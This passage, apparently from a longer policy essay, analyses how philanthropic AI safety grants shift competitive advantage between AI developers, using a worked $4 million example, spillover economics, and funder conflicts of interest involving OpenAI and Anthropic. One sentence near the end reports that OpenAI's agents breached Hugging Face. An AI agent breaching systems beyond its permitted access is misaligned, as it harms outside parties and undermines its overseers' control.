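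Replacement cost needs some adjustments. As the Inspect example showed, a developer can't gain more than a tool is worth to it, and the analyst has to subtract the cost of adapting the tool. Some things also take time to replace, however much a company spends. If a developer could build a tool for $2 million but would need eight months, the grant also gives it eight extra months of use, and the estimate should include their value.

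### The procedure

1. List everything the grant will produce that a developer could use, including by-products. A grant for a paper usually trains someone too.
2. Name the developers to compare. Each one's relative shift depends on who else is on the list, so choose the list before estimating any gains.
3. Record a baseline before the award. For each developer, write down which similar tools and staff it already has and what it would probably do without the grant. Doing this first keeps hindsight out of the estimate.
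4. Estimate each developer's gain in each channel, in replacement cost.
5. Subtract the counterfactual, meaning what the developer would have got without the grant.
6. Add up each developer's gains, then calculate the common gain and the relative shifts from the totals.
7. Repeat the calculation with low and high values for the most uncertain figures, and report the range.
8. Compare the estimate with what happened after one year and again after three. A year is long enough to see who uses a tool and where trainees took their first jobs. By the third year, trainees may have changed teams, a developer may have bought the tool and a regulator may have adopted it.

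Analysts can easily subtract too much for the counterfactual. They should subtract only what the developer would have got anyway at no extra cost, for instance because another charity was about to release a similar tool. If the developer would otherwise have built the tool itself, the money it saves counts as a gain, as with displaced research.

### A $4 million grant

Suppose a charity gives $4 million to a non-profit that will build an open tool for auditing AI agents and train ten people to use it. The analyst compares three developers. Developer A would have spent $2.2 million building its own tool but instead spends $0.2 million adapting the free one, so it saves $2 million. B has fewer products to audit and saves $1 million. C would only have hired consultants for a few audits, so it saves $0.5 million.

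Six of the trainees join A. A had offered jobs to four of them before the programme began, so the grant brings A only two additional hires. B gains one additional hire, and the other three trainees join an independent evaluator. The analyst values each additional hire at $1 million, roughly what a developer would have spent to find and train someone equally good.

| $ million | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
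| Saving from the tool | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of additional hires | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total gain | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Relative shift | +2.75 | −0.25 | −2.5 |

The common gain is $0.5 million. A gains $4 million and its rivals gain an average of $1.25 million, so A's relative shift is $2.75 million. B gains $2 million, but its rivals gain slightly more on average, so its relative shift is slightly negative.

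The result depends heavily on the assumption that A would have hired four of the six people anyway. If none of the six would have come without the grant, A gains $8 million and its relative shift is $6.75 million. The value of a hire is also uncertain, partly because a trainee who fills a vacancy may displace another good candidate. The next table shows A's relative shift, in millions of dollars, under different assumptions, with B gaining one additional hire in every case.

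| Additional hires by A | Each worth $0.5 million | Each worth $1 million | Each worth $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| 2 | +2.0 | +2.75 | +4.25 |
| 6 | +4.0 | +6.75 | +12.25 |

The range is very wide, although each extreme requires two unlikely values at once. An analyst with a spare week should spend it asking trainees which jobs they would otherwise have taken, ideally through a placement register, rather than refining the estimate of the tool's savings.

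A's relative shift also depends on which competitors are included. Leaving out C would cut it to $2 million, and adding a fourth developer that gains nothing would raise it to about $3.2 million.

### One grant or hundreds

If A spends $10 billion a year on research, it spends $2.75 million in less than two and a half hours and $6.75 million in less than six hours. A funder deciding whether to make one ordinary grant of this size can therefore give very little weight to the priced part of the relative shift, and a rough estimate that takes a day is good enough.

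The effects of individual grants can add up across a large portfolio. A funder with $1 billion a year could make 250 grants like this one. If each moved A ahead by $2.75 million, the total would be almost $690 million, or about 7% of A's research spending. Real grants wouldn't all favour one developer, but many could if the funder supports a lot of training programmes and the same company keeps hiring the graduates. The full procedure is most useful for whole programmes, very large grants and grants that give one developer special access.

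The estimate leaves out reputation and rules, though either could matter more than everything it includes. Suppose a regulator adopts the audit tool, and A can launch a product a week earlier because it already uses the tool. If the product brings in $1 billion a month, the extra week adds about $230 million in sales. But the analyst would also need to know the chance that the grant causes this. The expected gain is $0.23 million if the chance is 0.1% and $11.5 million if it is 5%, and nobody could say in advance which is closer to the truth.

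Adding such a guess to the total would swamp the figures the analyst can estimate. It is better to describe the possibility beside the total and name an early sign of it, such as a draft rule that mentions the tool. The same approach suits the rare grant that could change a developer's reputation, such as a grant that a charity and a developer announce together.

### How economists have measured spillovers

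Economists have long studied a similar problem. When a company does research, its competitors may learn from the research, but they may also lose customers to the company. *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects by measuring how close companies are in technology separately from how close they are in the market.

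An earlier draft, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2010), gives the example of IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola. All four worked on similar technology, but only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola competed in chips. If Intel did more research, both IBM and Motorola could learn from it, but only Motorola might lose sales. Comparing many such companies shows how much they gain by learning from each other's research and how much they lose when rivals do more of it.

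The measure of closeness in technology uses patents. If T_i lists the share of company i's patents in each technical field, then

closeness = (T_i · T_j) / (|T_i| × |T_j|)

Closeness is 1 for two companies with the same mix of patents and 0 for two with no field in common. It is 0.71 between a company that patents only software and one that splits its patents equally between software and chips. The same formula, applied to sales in each industry, gives closeness in the market. Adding up all other companies' research, weighted by closeness in patents, gives the amount of research a company could learn from. Weighting by closeness in the market instead gives the amount it could lose sales to.

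Companies in a promising field might all do more research and all prosper without learning anything from one another. To separate this effect from learning, the economists used changes in state and federal tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others for reasons that had little to do with their fields' promise. They found that the benefits of learning outweighed the harm from rivalry, and that the return to society was at least twice the return to the company doing the research.

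Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 2015 and covered 1,985 American companies. They estimated a return of 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the company, compared with 55.0% and 20.7% in the 2013 paper. In their formula, about 10 of the company's 13.6 percentage points come from business taken from competitors, and fewer than 4 from its own higher productivity. That split depends on an assumption about how much of a competitor's loss is lost output rather than lower prices, but it suggests that a company may do research largely to improve its position relative to competitors.

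These percentages should not be applied directly to AI. The calculation of returns treats all companies as equal in sales, research and links to one another, but a few AI companies are much larger than the rest. The effects also varied over time, which matters because AI is in a boom. In the decade around the dot-com boom, the estimated effect of learning on companies' market value was 48% larger than usual, and the effect of rivalry was 38% smaller.

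### From public grants to private patents

Other studies follow the effects of grants, which are closer to what a charity does. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) traces money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to the papers it paid for, and then to company patents that cited those papers. Expert committees score the applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order of score until its budget runs out. Funding is largely luck for applications near the cutoff, so some research areas get more money than expected and others get less.

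An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more company patents. Half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for, so an analyst who looked only at the intended disease would have missed them. The researchers also counted related patents that cited no NIH-funded paper. This total would not have risen if public money had merely replaced the companies' own research.

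Citations still miss anyone who learns from a project without citing it. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms using a method that does not rely on citations. For every patent produced by a firm that received a grant, others who benefited from spillovers produced three more. About 60% of the spillovers stayed in the United States, and many were in technologies quite different from those the grants had targeted.

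The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe an earlier version of the method in their *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*. The economists compared the wording of the department's calls for proposals with the wording of patents to identify the technologies each grant was meant to advance. Some states automatically added money to any federal grant a local firm won. These additions had little to do with the quality of the projects, so the economists could compare technologies that received the same federal funding but different amounts from the states.

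In that version, the estimate depends heavily on how closely a patent must match the grant's purpose to be counted. With a close match, each patent by a recipient came with about 0.5 more from other firms. With a loose match, the figure was 2.5. Under both definitions, firms in states with no recipients produced roughly 0.6 to 0.8 fewer patents in the supported technologies for each recipient's patent. The National Academies suggest that strategic behaviour among competitors could explain the drop. A grant can therefore increase total innovation while leading some competitors to innovate less.

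### Which designs would work for AI

The comparison of technology with markets works badly among frontier developers. There are only a handful of them, and they use similar technology to sell similar products, so an analyst can't separate what they gain by learning from one another from the customers they lose to one another. The comparison needs a company that uses the technology but sells something else, like IBM in the Intel example. A maker of self-driving cars might work. If a published safety method saved its engineers three months, that would help show the value of what they learned, because the carmaker has no customers to lose to a chatbot company.

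Matching texts looks more promising than tracing citations, because developers patent little of what they know about training models and often don't say where an idea came from. An analyst could compare the wording of funded papers with that of developers' technical reports, job advertisements and staff publications. But this would detect only what a developer chooses to write about, so the most secretive developer would seem to gain the least.

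Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff is probably the best design to copy, because funders control the cutoff. As the National Academies explain, the economist Sabrina Howell did this in 2017 with Energy Department application data to estimate how grants affected firms. An AI safety funder could keep its rankings of applications and make the same comparison, or draw lots among borderline applications.

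Suppose a group of funders uses a lottery to choose 100 of 200 borderline proposals to fund. Two years later, Developer A uses something close to what 30 of the funded proposals and 20 of the others described. For Developer B, the numbers are 15 and 13. The estimated effect of funding on adoption is therefore 10 percentage points at A and 2 at B. This suggests that A benefits more, but the margin of error on A's estimate is about 12 points, so the true effect could be zero. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take almost 600 proposals in each group. Most funders don't have that many borderline applications, so they would need to pool several years of decisions.

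Measuring a grant's effect wouldn't require waiting decades, as it can in medical research. RLHF went from a complete method to three competitors' products in 12 to 16 months.

### The OpenAI grant of 2017

Funders usually judge their own grants, and some have ties to the developers they would be comparing. In the best-known early case, Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving) gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on OpenAI's board. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took the seat.

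OpenAI received $30 million that its rivals did not, so the cash shifted its relative position by $30 million, or less if another donor would have stepped in. The effect of Open Philanthropy's endorsement is harder to estimate. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a critical post from 2017, argued that OpenAI had little need for the money and that the two organisations were really giving each other credibility. According to the post, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

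Open Philanthropy said it expected to do more good through the partnership than through the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy. Amodei and his sister later co-founded Anthropic.

It is hard to tell what the board seat achieved. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, one participant describes Sam Altman's offer as a friendly invitation, with no suggestion that OpenAI was selling the seat. According to another comment, it is "pretty tough in board dynamics generally to clearly establish counterfactual influence". Because of this difficulty, a funder knows that its grant helped one developer but not how much, if at all, it helped safety. A funder considering a similar deal could at least write down beforehand which decisions it hopes to influence, and check later whether it did.

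### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

Coefficient Giving now has more personal ties to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its top executives, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Joe Carlsmith, who led a research team at Coefficient Giving, left in 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said he was speaking only for himself and disclosed that communications staff at both organisations had seen the post before he published it.

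Coefficient has also had a financial tie to Anthropic through its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a secondary source, reports that they moved a $500 million stake in the company into a non-profit vehicle in 2025. As the first section noted, Coefficient now gives its own AI equity to a malaria charity by default, which weakens its financial motive but doesn't remove ties through friendship or marriage.

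Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked its chief executive, Alexander Berger, about the general suspicion that Coefficient serves Anthropic. Berger replied, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," and said he didn't think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others in the hostility between the two companies' chief executives. Most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune. Coefficient has acknowledged that it controls a large share of AI safety funding, and has asked other funders to "correct our blind spots".

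The ties don't show that any decision was biased. Coefficient may have turned down PauseAI because it disagrees with the group's strategy. A fair test would take applications that reviewers scored equally and check whether those likely to hurt Anthropic were funded less often. Coefficient has the data for this and could let an outsider do the analysis.

### Donations from Anthropic's owners

Anthropic and its founders may soon pay for a lot of safety research. The seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In March, Transformer put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, using the company's valuation at the time. Some of the money may not go to safety, since The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing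 AI backlash* (2026) says the company's fund may focus partly on the labour market.

The financial incentive to favour Anthropic is tiny for most grants. Suppose a donor owns 1.8% of Developer A, about the share of Anthropic that Transformer reports each founder holds, and pays for the $4 million audit tool and training programme. A gains $4 million, which raises the value of the donor's shares by perhaps $72,000, far too little to motivate the grant. But if the donor instead spends $4 million on policy work that wins A a rule worth $500 million, the shares gain $9 million. Conflicts of interest therefore matter most in grants that could affect rules, whose value to developers is also the hardest to estimate.

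A donor can be biased without expecting to profit. People who work at Anthropic mostly believe that its approach to safety is sensible, and they may fund research that shares its assumptions. One critic whom Transformer quotes expects them to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer also reports a more hopeful view from Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher. He warned that it is risky for companies to pay the people who hold them accountable, but he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's staff used their money to improve an industry that they know well. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

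Donations from frontier developers' staff pose the greatest risk to evaluators. Karnofsky has said that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the organisations that might review its safety claims. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. Three other safety non-profits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on donations from frontier developers' staff.

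TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a different problem. Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face in July, relies on philanthropic money. If the next wave of donations comes from shares in AI companies, a crash in those shares would cut evaluators' budgets just when investors were pressing the companies to save money. The grant in the title came from Coefficient, so this risk is mostly a future one. Evaluators could reduce it by asking donors to sell shares and give several years' funding upfront.

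### What each term does

A funder can't choose who learns from a published paper, but it can set conditions on the work it pays for.

| Term | Who gains most from it | Possible cost to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Open licence | Small developers, evaluators and universities | Attackers can study the tool |
| Access for all developers on the same day | Developers with no ties to the grantee | A developer that could use the work at once has to wait |
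| Release timing | Followers if early, developers with their own version if late | Models lack the safeguard during any delay |
| Disclosure of conflicts | Rivals of the developer with ties, and outside readers | Small, though some donors may withdraw |
| Support for jobs outside developers | All developers, fairly evenly | Fewer people build safeguards inside developers |

An open licence is a sensible default, but it doesn't stop A from improving the tool and keeping the improvements to itself. Some licences require companies to publish their changes, but most of these apply only if a company distributes the software, so A could still use its private version internally. Many companies also avoid code under such licences, and a safety tool that fewer developers use does less good.

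Same-day access prevents a head start if it covers drafts as well as the finished product. If A's engineers help design the audit tool, they may see it months before anyone else. An access log would show this. An exception makes sense when a grantee finds a flaw in one company's model, because that company needs time to fix the flaw before others hear about it.

The timing of publication is harder to decide. Some of the race models imply that holding a safety result back is better, but a funder rarely knows enough about developers' plans to apply them, and a delay certainly leaves some AI models without the safeguard. Prompt publication is therefore the better rule for most methods and tools, though work that reveals a danger may need a confidential report first.

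Grantees, the funder's staff and outside reviewers should all disclose shares, close relationships, recent employers and job offers. Disclosure takes little effort, but it only lets readers know that a conflict exists. For grants that could affect rules, anyone with a large stake in one developer should also stay out of the decision.

Supporting employers other than developers can change a grant's effect most when training is a large part of the grant. The funder can pay part of the salary of trainees who join an evaluator or a government institute, which usually can't match what developers offer. It can't realistically forbid trainees to join a developer, because California, where several frontier developers are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, and good applicants would avoid a programme that tried to impose one.

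The next table compares different terms for the $4 million grant, with amounts in millions of dollars. It assumes that early access is worth $1 million to A, that an engineer who helps C install the tool raises C's gain by $1 million, and that salary support persuades the two additional people who would have joined A to work for an evaluator instead.

| Terms | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain | Common gain | A's relative shift |
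|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +2.75 |
| Early access for A | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +3.75 |
| Engineer for C | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | +2.25 |
| Salary support | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.75 |
| Engineer and salary support | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.25 |

Together, the engineer and the salary support remove almost all of A's advantage and triple the common gain, but they also leave A with two fewer people working on its safeguards. If A has the most dangerous models, those two people might do more for safety inside A than at an evaluator, and that could easily matter more than a $2.5 million difference in competitive position.

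A relative shift of zero isn't always the right target. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead makes a careful leader safer, so a funder who trusts A might accept the original plan. A funder who doubts that A would use its lead for caution has more reason to pay for the extra terms. Either funder should write down its reasons before the award, because its view of A is as much a part of the forecast as the dollar figures, and it can test that view at the reviews after one and three years.
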